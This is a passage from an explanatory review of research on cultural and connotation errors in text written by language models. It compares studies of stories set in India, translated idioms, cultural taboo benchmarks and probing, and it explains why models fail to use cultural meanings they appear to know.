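| Bangladesh, English | 815 | 40.2% | 2.2 |

### Why American texts have the highest thick share

The American responses have the highest share of thick errors, and the gap is wider among the errors that people found. Among those errors, the thick share was 69.7 per cent for the American responses, 48.1 per cent for the Korean-language ones, 44.8 per cent for the Indonesian-language ones and 36.1 per cent for the Bengali ones. Because these figures are shares of the errors found, they do not show that models handle American culture worst.

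But the share of errors that are thick also depends on how many thin errors there are. If two stories each contain two thick errors, and one also has one misspelling while the other has six, the thick shares are 67 and 25 per cent, although the models handled both cultures equally well. Models write fluent English, so American readers had few language mistakes to mark. In the Bengali responses, plain language mistakes made up 59.9 per cent of the errors people found.

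JuICE suggests that obvious mistakes may also distract readers from subtle ones. A reader who stops at every other line for a grammatical mistake may not notice an odd scent. If so, the Bengali responses contain thick errors that nobody marked.

Language quality can't explain everything. The same models answered the same questions in two languages, and for Indonesia and Bangladesh the thick share was higher in English, as expected if language quality were the cause. For South Korea, however, it was slightly lower in English than in Korean.

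Counting thick errors per response changes the ranking, and the American responses tie for the fewest. Much of this difference comes from the two models that searched for errors, which reported four to six times as many errors of all kinds in the Bengali responses as in the American ones. By a rough calculation, people found about one confirmed thick error per response in both groups. The American annotators marked 0.31 serious errors per response, compared with 1.21 in the Bengali responses. None of these figures shows that models understand the United States worst.

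### Stories set in India

Bhagat and colleagues did the largest study of a single country, looking for cultural misrepresentations in stories set in India. To list the possible errors, they had nine people in three discussion groups, and 15 more working individually, read English stories by GPT-4 about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life where the readers came from. All the readers belonged to one academic institution, and their average age was about 24. The researchers gave the readers' comments 18 labels, then merged these into seven categories at weekly meetings. One researcher then sorted all the comments again to check for new kinds of problems.

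| Category | What a story contained | What a participant objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | *Khakhra* as a freshly cooked breakfast | It is usually a ready-to-eat snack |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune decorated for a wedding | No single wedding takes over a city |
| Cliché | Filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian home | Many people there prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | "Kolkata fish curry" | The city's fish dishes have their own names |
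| Factual error | A camel ride into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | *Phuphaji* for an aunt | The word means the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | A ticket for a ride on a school bus | School buses don't issue tickets |

For the main study, the researchers hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages through AI4Bharat, a language-technology lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Each annotator read five stories of about 1,000 words, set in a place they knew. Some stories were in English and others were in the annotator's own language, one of 13 Indian languages. Six models wrote the stories from 12 prompts, such as a visit to a local market, a tourist's stay with a family and a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal wish.

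The annotators marked 2,925 misrepresentations in 540 stories, an average of 5.42 per story, and found at least one in 88 per cent of the stories. The 88 per cent includes stories whose only fault was a misspelling or a plot error, so the share with an error about Indian culture must be somewhat lower.

Readers also rated how relatable each story was, giving an average of 3.25 out of 5. Stories with more misrepresentations tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.27, so much of what makes a story relatable seems to depend on something other than the passages readers marked.

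### Language, place and blandness

Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56 per cent more misrepresentations than English ones. Stories in nine languages with less available training text, including Odia and Punjabi, had about four times as many as English ones. Most of the increase came from language mistakes.

Cultural inaccuracies were less common in the Indian languages than in English, averaging 0.8 per story in English, 0.7 in the four better-resourced Indian languages and 0.4 in the other nine. This is likely because the stories in Indian languages mentioned fewer culturally specific things, such as foods, clothes and rituals, which left fewer chances for error. Bhagat and colleagues counted words for such things and found that the typical story had 8 fewer in the better-resourced languages than in English, and 11 fewer in the others.

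Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people also had about one more misrepresentation than stories set in cities of over a million. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most, perhaps because less has been written online about small towns. The pattern held for five of the six models, but the effect was small.

Blandness also affects comparisons between models. Llama 3.3 had the fewest misrepresentations per story, 3.5, but its stories also mentioned the fewest cultural items.

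| Model | Misrepresentations per story | Cultural items per story | Share of items misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% |
| Aya | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% |

Llama drops from first place to fourth when models are ranked by the share of cultural items they got wrong. A count of connotation errors would also favor stories with few cultural items, because a story that doesn't mention flowers, food or shrines can't get their connotations wrong. The researchers consider generic stories a failure in themselves, and participants were dissatisfied with them too.

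### Where connotation errors fall in the Indian study

None of the seven categories is for connotation, but some of the objections would fit JuICE's definition of a connotation error. One story placed stalls selling chicken tikka near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest shrine in Sikhism. A participant objected that serving meat there would violate religious custom and could upset visitors. The story treats a sacred place as an ordinary tourist attraction, but Bhagat and colleagues list the objection under cultural inaccuracies.

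That category also includes a story in which a wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear in Maharashtra. A reader there might take her for the bride, much as a British reader would wonder about a guest in a white veil. The ornament and setting are real, but the story is wrong about what wearing the ornament signals.

The passage most similar to the jasmine sentence is about *kolam*, patterns that people in South India draw on the ground outside their homes. The story presented a complex *kolam* as a sign that the woman of the house was educated and artistic. The annotator thought linking the drawing to a woman's education was inappropriate, and labelled the passage a cliché. As with the sentence in JuICE, a local reader rejects the stated meaning.

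Jasmine also came up as a cliché in one of the early discussions. A participant complained that a story had "a very high focus on Jasmine" and couldn't see why. The complaint was about the flower seeming to be there to make the scene look Indian to outsiders, not about ghosts, which puts it closer to the unwelcome associations that Qadri and colleagues heard about in their workshops.

Other cases are harder to classify. An annotator marked *pakhala*, a dish of fermented rice, as unlikely at a wedding in Odisha, explaining in the published comment only that people don't typically serve it at weddings. This would be a connotation error if guests took the dish as a sign that the family was poor or stingy, and incoherence if it simply isn't wedding food. Connotation errors are therefore spread over at least two categories, and probably three, mixed with many other kinds of mistakes, so estimating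 their number would require rereading the 2,925 comments.

### Emotional expression

JuICE's definition also covers emotional resonance, and a character's feelings can strike readers as wrong even if every object in the scene is right. Psychologists call emotions such as friendliness and guilt socially engaging because they bind people together. They call emotions such as pride and anger disengaging because they assert a person's independence. In an earlier study, 598 people from the United States, Mexico and Chile rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. The European Americans gave higher ratings to disengaging emotions, and the Latin Americans to engaging ones.

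In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told each model to answer as a person from one of the three groups, and repeated every question 190 times so they could compare the whole spread of the models' answers with people's.

All six models matched the Latin American pattern and reversed the American one. Their imaginary Americans, like their Mexicans and Chileans, expressed engaging emotions more strongly. Matching the Latin American pattern is weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because a model that made everybody warm and considerate would get the same result. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable may contribute to this.

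The researchers compared the models with eight patterns from the human study. A model gained a point for each pattern it reproduced and lost one for each it reversed, and the totals ranged from 1 to 4. The questions in the Mexican and Chilean versions were in Spanish, as in the human study. When the researchers repeated these versions in English, every model's score rose by one to four points.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. The researchers measured this with the effective number of answers,

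N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the proportion of responses that chose point i on the scale. If everyone chooses the same point, N is 1, and if they spread evenly over all six, N is 6. For people, the average was 4.94 in the United States and 5.26 in both Mexico and Chile. The models averaged 2.79 for the United States, 3.3 for Mexico and 3.23 for Chile.

If the same tendency appears in fiction, the models' American characters will all react to good news in much the same way. However, the result comes from a questionnaire, and nobody has tested whether readers notice anything wrong with the emotions in the models' stories. It does suggest that models can be unreliable about Americans even though so much of their training text is American.

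### Proverbs and metaphors

Proverbs often depend on connotation. "A rolling stone gathers no moss" began as a warning against restlessness, but many Americans now hear it as praise for keeping active. In Japan, where gardeners prize moss, the older meaning is still familiar. A model that writes a story around a translated proverb may give the story a different moral, even if it keeps the proverb's wording.

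*Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models (Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen and Phi-3) wrote stories based on proverbs. The researchers took widely used English and Arabic proverbs from Tatoeba, an online collection of translated sentences, and gave the models either the original or a translation. The models wrote 6,624 stories from originals and 6,346 from translations. There are 278 fewer stories from translations because Qwen left some incomplete or badly formatted, so the difference doesn't measure cultural mistakes.

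Comparing the two sets can show how translation changes a story, but a change isn't necessarily an error. If a story about moss turns from a warning into praise for a new audience, the new version may suit that audience better, though only readers from that audience's culture could judge whether it does.

In a study with a similar design, *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor grounded in a particular culture, and told it to avoid tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes. They used five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and five countries, plus a version that named no country. The model produced 20 metaphors for each combination, 600 in total, all in English.

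Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 used the same image, a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside merges with the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Most of the metaphors for death in China were about a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an old Chinese idiom. The researchers also used a program to convert each metaphor into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured the average distance between metaphors in a group, where 0 means identical and 2 is the maximum. The distance was 0.066 for death in India but 0.210 for death in Japan, so naming a country didn't always narrow the range of metaphors.

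The clay pot has the right associations for readers who know the philosophy. It would be out of place in a story about a Muslim or Christian family in India, but the prompt specified no religion. As with the emotions, the problem appears only when someone reads many outputs together. If a whole class used the model to write a poem about death in India, almost every poem might include a broken pot.

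The researchers also tested whether the model assumed an American outlook when they named no country. For each concept, they compared how close the metaphors written without a named country were to the American ones and to those for each of the other four countries. In six of the 20 comparisons, three of them about death, they were significantly closer to the American ones. In two they were closer to the other country's, and in 12 there was no significant difference. The evidence for an American default is therefore fairly strong for death and weak for family and success. Nobody from any of the five countries rated the metaphors, so the study measures their sameness and similarity but not whether they are errors.

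### Translating phrases with cultural associations

The source text of a translation already has its own associations, so a reader can compare them with those of the translation. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, collected 7,959 Chinese sentences with English translations, each containing a phrase whose meaning depends on culture. They used GPT-5 to find candidates in literature, film subtitles, news and official publications, and trained annotators checked each one. Idioms, proverbs and similar expressions make up 31.6 per cent of the collection and religious terms 7.8 per cent.

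They sort mistranslations into seven types. The invented examples below translate a sentence that literally says everyone knew Old Wang had worn a green hat for years. In China, saying that a man wears a green hat implies that his wife is unfaithful.

| Type of error | Invented translation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Everyone knew Old Wang. | The phrase is gone |
| Literalisation | Everyone knew Old Wang had worn a green hat for years. | English readers picture a hat |
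| Sense error | Everyone knew Old Wang had been a greenhorn for years. | The meaning is wrong |
| Neutralisation | Everyone knew Old Wang had been unhappily married for years. | The particular humiliation is lost |
| Mis-substitution | Everyone knew Old Wang had been henpecked for years. | The English idiom is about a different humiliation |
| Pragmatic shift | It was understood that Mr Wang's wife had regrettably formed another attachment. | Village gossip has become tactful |
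| Over-interpretation | Everyone knew Old Wang had worn a green hat for years, as weak husbands do. | The translator added a judgement |

Several of these types involve connotation, especially neutralisation, mis-substitution and pragmatic shift. When a translation has more than one problem, the annotator records only the one that comes first in a fixed order, from omission to over-interpretation. Counts of the types later in the order may therefore be too low.

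The boundary between adaptation and error is also unclear. One of the collection's own reference translations renders a Chinese proverb, that a good horse doesn't go back to eat old grass, as "A good man never looks back once he has moved on". This reads well and keeps the advice but drops the horse, which a strict annotator could call neutralisation.

Han and colleagues report that current systems often misinterpret, generalise or omit such phrases even in fluent translations, but they give no overall error rate in their text. Their results are a reason to distrust error rates based on older automatic scores. BLEU, which counts overlapping words between a translation and a reference, had a correlation of only 0.30 with people's judgements of whether the phrase was right. A literal translation can share most of its words with the reference and still get the meaning of the phrase wrong. The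 best of the five standard scores they tested had a correlation of 0.45.

### Recalling a symbol and explaining it well

Quizzes measure whether a model can identify a symbol when asked about it. For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers used local sources to write 1,064 questions in 11 languages, each with one short, verifiable answer. Each of 21 models answered every question five times. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 67.9 per cent of the time, and the two weakest 24.9 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the responses, but only by checking them against the answer key.

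The researchers sorted roughly 43,600 wrong answers by type. The most common error for every model was misidentifying a cultural practice, belief or symbol, which accounted for 20,614 answers overall (47.3 per cent). Another 21.1 per cent confused historical events or dates, and 19.0 per cent got a local term or idiom wrong.

This doesn't mean symbols are especially hard. About 55 per cent of the questions concerned beliefs, customs, or cultural products and symbols, so a model that did equally badly on every subject would make about half its mistakes there. GPT-5.5 also had similar combined scores for cultural products and symbols (55.0), beliefs (55.7) and history (52.5). The combined score balances the share of all questions a model got right against the share of attempted questions it got right.

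Each question in this test has only one correct answer, so the test penalizes false statements but not true ones with the wrong connotations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call factual knowledge necessary but not sufficient, since a model may have the facts and still use them inappropriately.

The Saudi study by Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues at the AI company Perle gave models more opportunities to make such mistakes. Saudi experts wrote 31 prompts in dialect, most of them asking what an expression meant or how to respond to it. One expression literally asks God to whiten a person's face but is a warm compliment about honour. In another prompt, a man says something that sounds like a blessing as he walks away from an argument, and the user asks whether to feel relieved. The researchers note that a literal blessing can be a veiled threat in Saudi speech.

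Four models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3) answered every prompt. Human scorers gave points for each part of the correct explanation and deducted points for mistakes the model added:

score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / points available

Average scores ranged from 42.7 to 53.1 per cent. Every model scored below zero on at least one prompt, meaning its mistakes outweighed what it got right.

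The scorers recorded 466 errors across these prompts. Ambiguous framing, which gives an expression the wrong tone or importance, accounted for 37.3 per cent of them, missing elements for 18.0 per cent, and hallucination, which means inventing information, for 11.2 per cent. GPT-5.6 made 37 framing errors and six hallucinations.

That result appears to contradict the quiz, in which misidentification was the most common mistake, but the difference may come mostly from the format. A short answer leaves much less room for errors of tone than an explanation of a compliment does. The two studies also tested different models, and the quiz had no Arabic questions. Not all framing errors are connotation errors, since the category includes answers that are just too formal. The researchers published no figures on agreement between scorers.

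Even the Saudi prompts specify which expression the model should consider. A request for a story doesn't, so a model that can explain the compliment might still use it in the wrong scene. Bhagat and colleagues tested the gap between explaining something and using it correctly more directly, with a quiz made from the mistakes in their stories.

### Which figures can be compared

The best-known percentages from these studies look alike but measure different things.

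| Study | Figure | What it is a share of | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JuICE* | 40.5% thick | Errors that people confirmed | Two people, after which a model sorted most of the errors |
| Bhagat and colleagues | 88% with a misrepresentation | Stories | One reader per story |
| Chen and colleagues | 47.3% about practices, beliefs or symbols | Wrong answers to factual questions | A model with an answer key |
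| Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues | 37.3% ambiguous framing | Errors in answers about Saudi expressions and customs | Human scorers with a checklist |
| Chang and colleagues | 17 of 20 with the same image | Metaphors for death in India | Nobody judged them for errors |

The 88 per cent for stories is the share of texts that have a problem, while the 47.3 per cent for short answers is the share of wrong answers that have a particular kind of problem. Comparing the two therefore can't show that stories do worse. If models made half as many mistakes of every kind on the quiz, the 47.3 per cent would stay the same.

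The per-sentence error rates for the Indian stories and JuICE are similar largely by coincidence, so comparing them can mislead. Readers of the Indian stories marked a misrepresentation about once every five sentences, with a single reader per story. JuICE has an error about once every four and a half sentences, but that figure combines the confirmed findings of two people and two models. JuICE's human annotators alone marked an error about once every 14 sentences, before anyone checked their work.

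The choice of questions also affects the rates. The Saudi researchers revised or dropped any prompt that a model answered perfectly in a trial, and the quiz writers reviewed questions that were easy for models. This helps separate good models from bad ones, but it makes failure look more common than it would be in everyday use. JuICE's prompts are closer to ordinary requests.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the prompts and the method of judging stay the same. For example, one can reasonably say that Gemini 2.5 Pro misrepresented a smaller share of cultural items than Aya did in stories set in India, or that JuICE's annotators and models together found more errors in Bengali responses about Bangladesh than in English ones. Each claim holds only for the models tested.

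To calculate a rate for connotation errors, we would need to count the errors and the occasions on which a model could have made one. The closest figure is the share of cultural items misrepresented in the Indian stories, which was between 4.5 and 11.4 per cent. This includes every kind of mistake about those items, so the share with a wrong connotation is probably lower. But it covers only recognisably cultural things, such as foods and rituals, so the sentence in JuICE about the Black tutor would be left out because it contains no such item.

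## Why models make errors about meanings they know

A language model might call the scent of jasmine peaceful in a story set in Java because it never learned the Javanese association between jasmine and spirits, or because it learned the association but didn't use it. The reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. Training on more text about Java would help in the first case but might not in the second.

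Researchers can tell these causes apart by testing the same piece of knowledge twice. They first ask about it directly, for example "What does a sudden smell of jasmine at night suggest to many Javanese people?" They then set a task where the answer matters but the prompt doesn't mention it, such as writing a story about a boy who visits his grandfather. A model that fails both tests probably lacks the association. A model that answers the question correctly but still describes jasmine as peaceful in the story has a knowledge–behaviour gap, where "knowing" means only giving the right answer when asked.

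### The green hat

CulShield, a benchmark by He and colleagues, applies this method to 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. It has three kinds of question, in English, Chinese and Spanish. The green hat, which in China implies that a man's wife is unfaithful, can illustrate each kind.

| Kind of question | Number in each language | Green-hat example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
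| Direct | 6,889 | Can one give a green hat to a Chinese man? | No |
| Over-sensitivity | 4,547 | Can one give a green hat to a Saudi man? | Yes |
| Cultural trap | 4,415 | Help me pick out a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend | Explain what the hat implies, and don't recommend one |

A model could do very well on the direct questions by answering no to everything. The over-sensitivity questions guard against this by testing whether a model treats something as taboo in a culture where it is acceptable, for example by objecting to a green hat for a Saudi man. The researchers made these questions by swapping in another country at random and checking that the answer had changed.

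A cultural-trap question is a harmless-looking request whose obvious answer would break a taboo that the request doesn't mention. The trap in the table comes from a companion set that the researchers wrote for training models. Someone who asks for a stylish green hat presumably doesn't know about the taboo, and a model that recommends an emerald fedora has done exactly what they asked.

The ten models in the study failed between 63 and 92 per cent of the trap questions, depending on the model and the language. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also matched the two tests taboo by taboo. These are its results in English, as percentages of all the taboos:

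| | Respected the taboo | Broke the taboo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it | 27.2 | 68.2 | 95.4 |
| Didn't know it | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

GPT-4o-mini knew 95.4 per cent of the taboos and broke about 71 per cent of those (68.2 / 95.4). It broke about 73 per cent of the few it didn't know (3.3 / 4.5), so knowing a taboo made almost no difference to whether the model broke it. By the same calculation, another model, Qwen3-8B, broke 69 per cent of the taboos it knew and 62 per cent of those it didn't. If ignorance were the main cause of the failures, both models should have done far better on the taboos they knew.

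### How CulShield counts knowledge and violations

The 71 per cent figure probably overestimates how often the model would offend somebody. GPT-4o graded the replies and was instructed to count a reply as a violation if it avoided the harm but didn't identify the trap. A model that answered the hat request by suggesting a navy scarf, without saying why, would fail. The grader agreed well with people who applied similar rules (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85), but under the rules a model can fail either by breaking a taboo or by not pointing it out.

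The measure of knowledge may also overstate what the model knows. GPT-4o-mini got only 76 per cent of the direct questions right in English, yet it counts as knowing 95 per cent of the taboos. There are more than three direct questions for each taboo. If one right answer was enough to count as knowing a taboo, lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions would have inflated the 95 per cent figure.

GPT-4o also wrote the trap questions, following instructions to produce requests that would push a model to ignore the taboo. A second model and human reviewers checked them, but some of the sample questions are poor tests of cultural understanding. One is openly about how a heavy smoker gets around Spain's ban on smoking in public places. Another requests a short story in which two characters bond over cigarettes in a busy Spanish café, but a story can show people breaking a rule without getting its meaning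 wrong.

Many of the taboos came from travel sites and blogs, such as Rough Guides and World Nomads, along with better references such as the Cultural Atlas, an Australian guide to national customs. The researchers kept a taboo if it came from an authoritative source or appeared in at least two places, and three experts checked each one. However, two travel sites may have copied the same list. Such lists cover gifts and table manners well but are less likely to cover what a smell means at night. The taboos they repeat most are probably the ones models know best, so the gap could be smaller for obscure associations, and more of those errors could come from ignorance.

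He et al. found that training on 658 worked examples of traps, together with other material, greatly reduced the failures. This suggests that the models already knew many of the 2,021 taboos, since so few examples would be unlikely to teach them all from scratch. However, the examples also taught the models to refuse and explain, which the grader rewards, so some of the improvement may come from that.

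### Questions made from the stories' own mistakes

Bhagat and colleagues tested the same gap with errors that models had already made. Readers marked the mistakes in machine-written stories set in India, and GPT-4.1 turned each mistake and the reader's comment into a question that makes sense without the story. For example, one story put the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a war hero from Manipur, at the Polo Ground. The question became where in Manipur the statue is, and the answer is the Khongjom War Memorial. Sixty-one people checked the questions and corrected or removed the bad ones. The final set, TALES-QA, has 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages.

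The six models that wrote the stories answered, on average, 76.9 per cent of the English questions and 59.8 per cent of the Indian-language questions correctly, although 88 per cent of the stories contained errors. These averages include questions about other models' mistakes, so it would be fairer to test each model only on questions about its own.

| Model | Own mistakes, English | Own mistakes, Indian languages |
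|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 86.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.1% | 61.7% |
| Aya | 72.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 71.2% | 63.0% |

The averages for a model's own mistakes are almost the same, at about 76 per cent in English and 60 per cent in Indian languages. So models could correct roughly three-quarters of the English mistakes that were turned into questions. Ignorance might explain the rest, and about two-fifths of the mistakes in Indian languages. It is the likelier explanation for most of Aya's mistakes in Indian languages.

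These shares are rough. About 43 per cent of the English questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false, so guessing raises the scores. The wording can also help a model answer correctly. The question about *pakhala*, the rice dish in the Odisha wedding story, lists it with two other dishes and asks which one people don't typically serve at wedding feasts. This tells the model to compare dishes by their suitability for a wedding, which the story request did not. Some questions barely test cultural knowledge, such as the one about *kolam*, which asks which of two sentences is a cliché.

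Bhagat and colleagues conclude that a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the errors. They leave the explanation to future research.

### Newer models

CulShield and TALES-QA tested models from 2024 and 2025. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on later models, using 1,000 scenarios from ten countries. A language model drafted the scenarios, and two native speakers from each country chose the best. Each scenario hides a sensitive detail inside a larger task. In a Turkish one, the user mentions in passing a plan that involves throwing away bread, which people in Türkiye consider disrespectful.

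| Model | Recognised the problem when asked directly | Recognised it inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 87.9% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% |

The gap remains, at 15 to 21 percentage points, but is much smaller than GPT-4o-mini's in CulShield. The difference may reflect better models, better questions or both. As in CulShield, a model gets credit only for mentioning the problem. GPT-5.2 did the grading here and agreed with human graders on 87.6 per cent of a sample.

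*CultureForest* (2026) shows how much such results depend on the scoring. Its 5,378 questions cover 53 countries and regions, and each describes a situation to which three local norms apply. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored above 90 per cent when they had to pick the best of four possible actions. When they had to judge each action separately and get all four right, they scored between 50 and 54 per cent. The stricter scoring could account for much of this drop. A model that judged each action correctly 85 per cent of the time would get all four right only about 52 per cent of the time if its mistakes were independent (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52).

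The researchers also checked whether each model knew the norms, by asking whether a norm was true and whether its opposite was true. Models did better on questions whose norms they knew. But among the leading models, GPT-5.2 scored best at judging actions and knew the fewest norms. Adding the three norms to the prompt raised scores without changing the models' ranking. Both results suggest that applying a norm is a separate skill from knowing it.

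In a third format, models wrote free answers, and a small model trained for the purpose estimated whether each answer followed a norm, broke it or did neither. For norms that people should never break, the three leading models' answers broke the norm in about 0.5 per cent of cases and neither followed nor broke it in about 30 per cent. An older model, Llama-3.1-8B, also broke such norms in about 0.5 per cent of cases, yet it failed 82 per cent of CulShield's English traps. CulShield steers a model towards the forbidden act and counts silence about the norm as a failure, whereas *CultureForest* asks how to behave in a situation and counts silence as neutral. A user who follows the advice might not offend anyone in either case.

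Models may also know less than these tests suggest. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated the acceptability of 15 everyday behaviours, such as kissing, talking and reading a newspaper, in ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted each society's average ratings. On average, the differences they predicted between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33.

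The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in behaviour that some find vulgar. If so, a model could easily be right about a famous taboo such as the green hat but predict poorly how people in two countries would feel about someone talking in a quiet place. Jasmine's meaning in Java probably falls between these two cases, since it appears in ghost stories but not on every list of travel tips. The researchers can't tell whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to bring it out.

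### Looking for knowledge inside the model

Other researchers look for the knowledge in a model's internal calculations instead of its answers. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises these numbers in a series of steps called layers. Researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to predict something, such as a culture, from the numbers in one layer.

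Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, used probes to study what 18 open models know about mythology. They listed 27 roles, such as the sun god, in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Egyptian and Chinese. They then compared three ways of testing whether a model connects a figure with its tradition:

| Test | Average success |
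|---|---|
| A probe identifies the tradition from the model's internal numbers | 79% |
| The model picks the right figure from ten options | 67% |
| The model produces the figure's name | 26% |

The researchers conclude that models represent cultural differences internally but often fail to express them. The probe result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a program that saw only the spelling of the names could identify the tradition 60 per cent of the time. The probe also identifies a tradition from a name, but the model has to produce a name for a given tradition, which can be harder. For example, many people who would recognise Ukko as Finnish couldn't name the Finnish sky god.

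The difference between picking a name and producing one is more informative, because both tasks start from the same role and tradition. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, picked the right figure 86 per cent of the time but produced the name only 31 per cent of the time. In the same way, a quiz about jasmine gives the model both the flower and the ghost, while a story doesn't. Chelombitko and colleagues expect similar failures wherever training text covers a fact but a dominant culture supplies an easy default. They call this a conjecture that still needs testing outside folklore.

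### The commonest association

A model may fail to use a meaning it knows because common associations are more likely to appear in its output than rare ones. If English-language text mostly connects an evening scent of jasmine with calm or romance, a model is likely to continue with those associations.

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied the foods and clothes that the model OLMo-7B associates with 110 cultures. They gave it openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 endings for each culture and topic. They then searched OLMo-7B's training text, which its developers had published, for the foods and clothes the model had mentioned.

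Only 46 per cent of the foods and 26 per cent of the clothes were distinctively linked in the training text to any culture the model produced them for. The model produced some of the others, such as chicken and jeans, for at least half of the cultures, and the more often a word appeared in the training text, the more cultures the model produced it for. The model also assigned things associated with frequently mentioned cultures to other cultures, for example by describing some Korean neighbours as wearing kimonos.

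OLMo-7B is a small, fairly old model, and the study concerns which objects it mentions, not what they mean. *From Word to World* (2025) is closer to connotation. It compares the words that models and people from different cultures associate with cues such as "red", and finds cultural bias in the models' associations. Chang and colleagues found a bias towards American metaphors when they named no country, but only for some concepts. Nobody seems to have counted how often jasmine appears with peace and how often with ghosts in a model's training text, so this explanation of the jasmine sentence is plausible but untested.

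Frequency can't fully explain these errors. Chelombitko and colleagues asked for each mythological name in five differently worded questions. When a model got all five wrong, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1 per cent of the time. If a famous name like Zeus had simply replaced the right one, the wrong answers should have agreed much more often. The influence of famous names was clearer in the multiple-choice test, where the Greek equivalent accounted for 49 per cent of the mistakes about Roman figures.

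### Missing cues

A direct question about whether a green hat is an acceptable gift contains a strong hint that a request for shopping advice lacks, since people rarely ask such a question unless they have some doubt. The rare association may become likely enough to appear only when the prompt contains such a hint.

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. They then tested seven models with questions that offered an American answer and a local one, such as a choice between two first names. Adding a sentence like "I live in Turkey" to an English question usually produced the local answer at least ten percentage points more often than asking in Turkish without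 it. A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed most of the gap.

The researchers also recorded how the sentence about the user's country changed the internal numbers of one model, Gemma 2 9B. They then added the average change to those numbers while the model answered questions that named no country. In questions about cities, the share of local answers rose from 43 per cent to as much as 80 per cent. Since the prompt contained no new information, the model must already have had much of the knowledge needed to give local answers.

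More specific hints can also help. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked for sunscreen advice adds suitable clothing to its recommendations when researchers supply a relevant cultural norm. The example illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it, and stating the norm may have given the model new knowledge as well as a cue.

The request for the jasmine story clearly named the country, which was enough for the model to write *Kakek* and *pendopo* but not enough to prevent the error. Nothing in the request suggested that the smell mattered. Naming a country may prompt a model to recall local names and buildings more readily than what each thing in a scene means there.

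Missing cues are probably not the only obstacle, because models that reason in writing before they answer could produce the cue themselves, yet reasoning helps only a little. In CulShield, it reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate on English traps from 76 to 69 per cent, and the larger Qwen3-14B's from 73 to 67 per cent. *CultureForest* also reports only modest gains from reasoning. Models may seldom use the reasoning to consider what a gift or a flower means, but neither study tested this.

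### The language of the prompt

The language of a prompt can also act as a cue. MIT Sloan's press release *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes an experiment with ChatGPT and the Chinese model ERNIE. The researchers gave both models psychological questionnaires 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. In Chinese, the answers put more weight on relationships and context. The models were also more likely in Chinese to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" than one about "your future". Telling the models to answer as a Chinese person had a similar effect in English.

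Asking about a culture in its own language doesn't always bring out more knowledge of it. In the mythology study, models named Chinese and Finnish figures slightly more often when asked in Chinese and Finnish. But they named Greek figures 24 percentage points more often in English than in modern Greek. The researchers think this reflects which language people mostly use to write about each mythology. If they are right, a question about Javanese ghosts might work best in Indonesian or Javanese, while one about a custom that foreign anthropologists made famous might work best in English.

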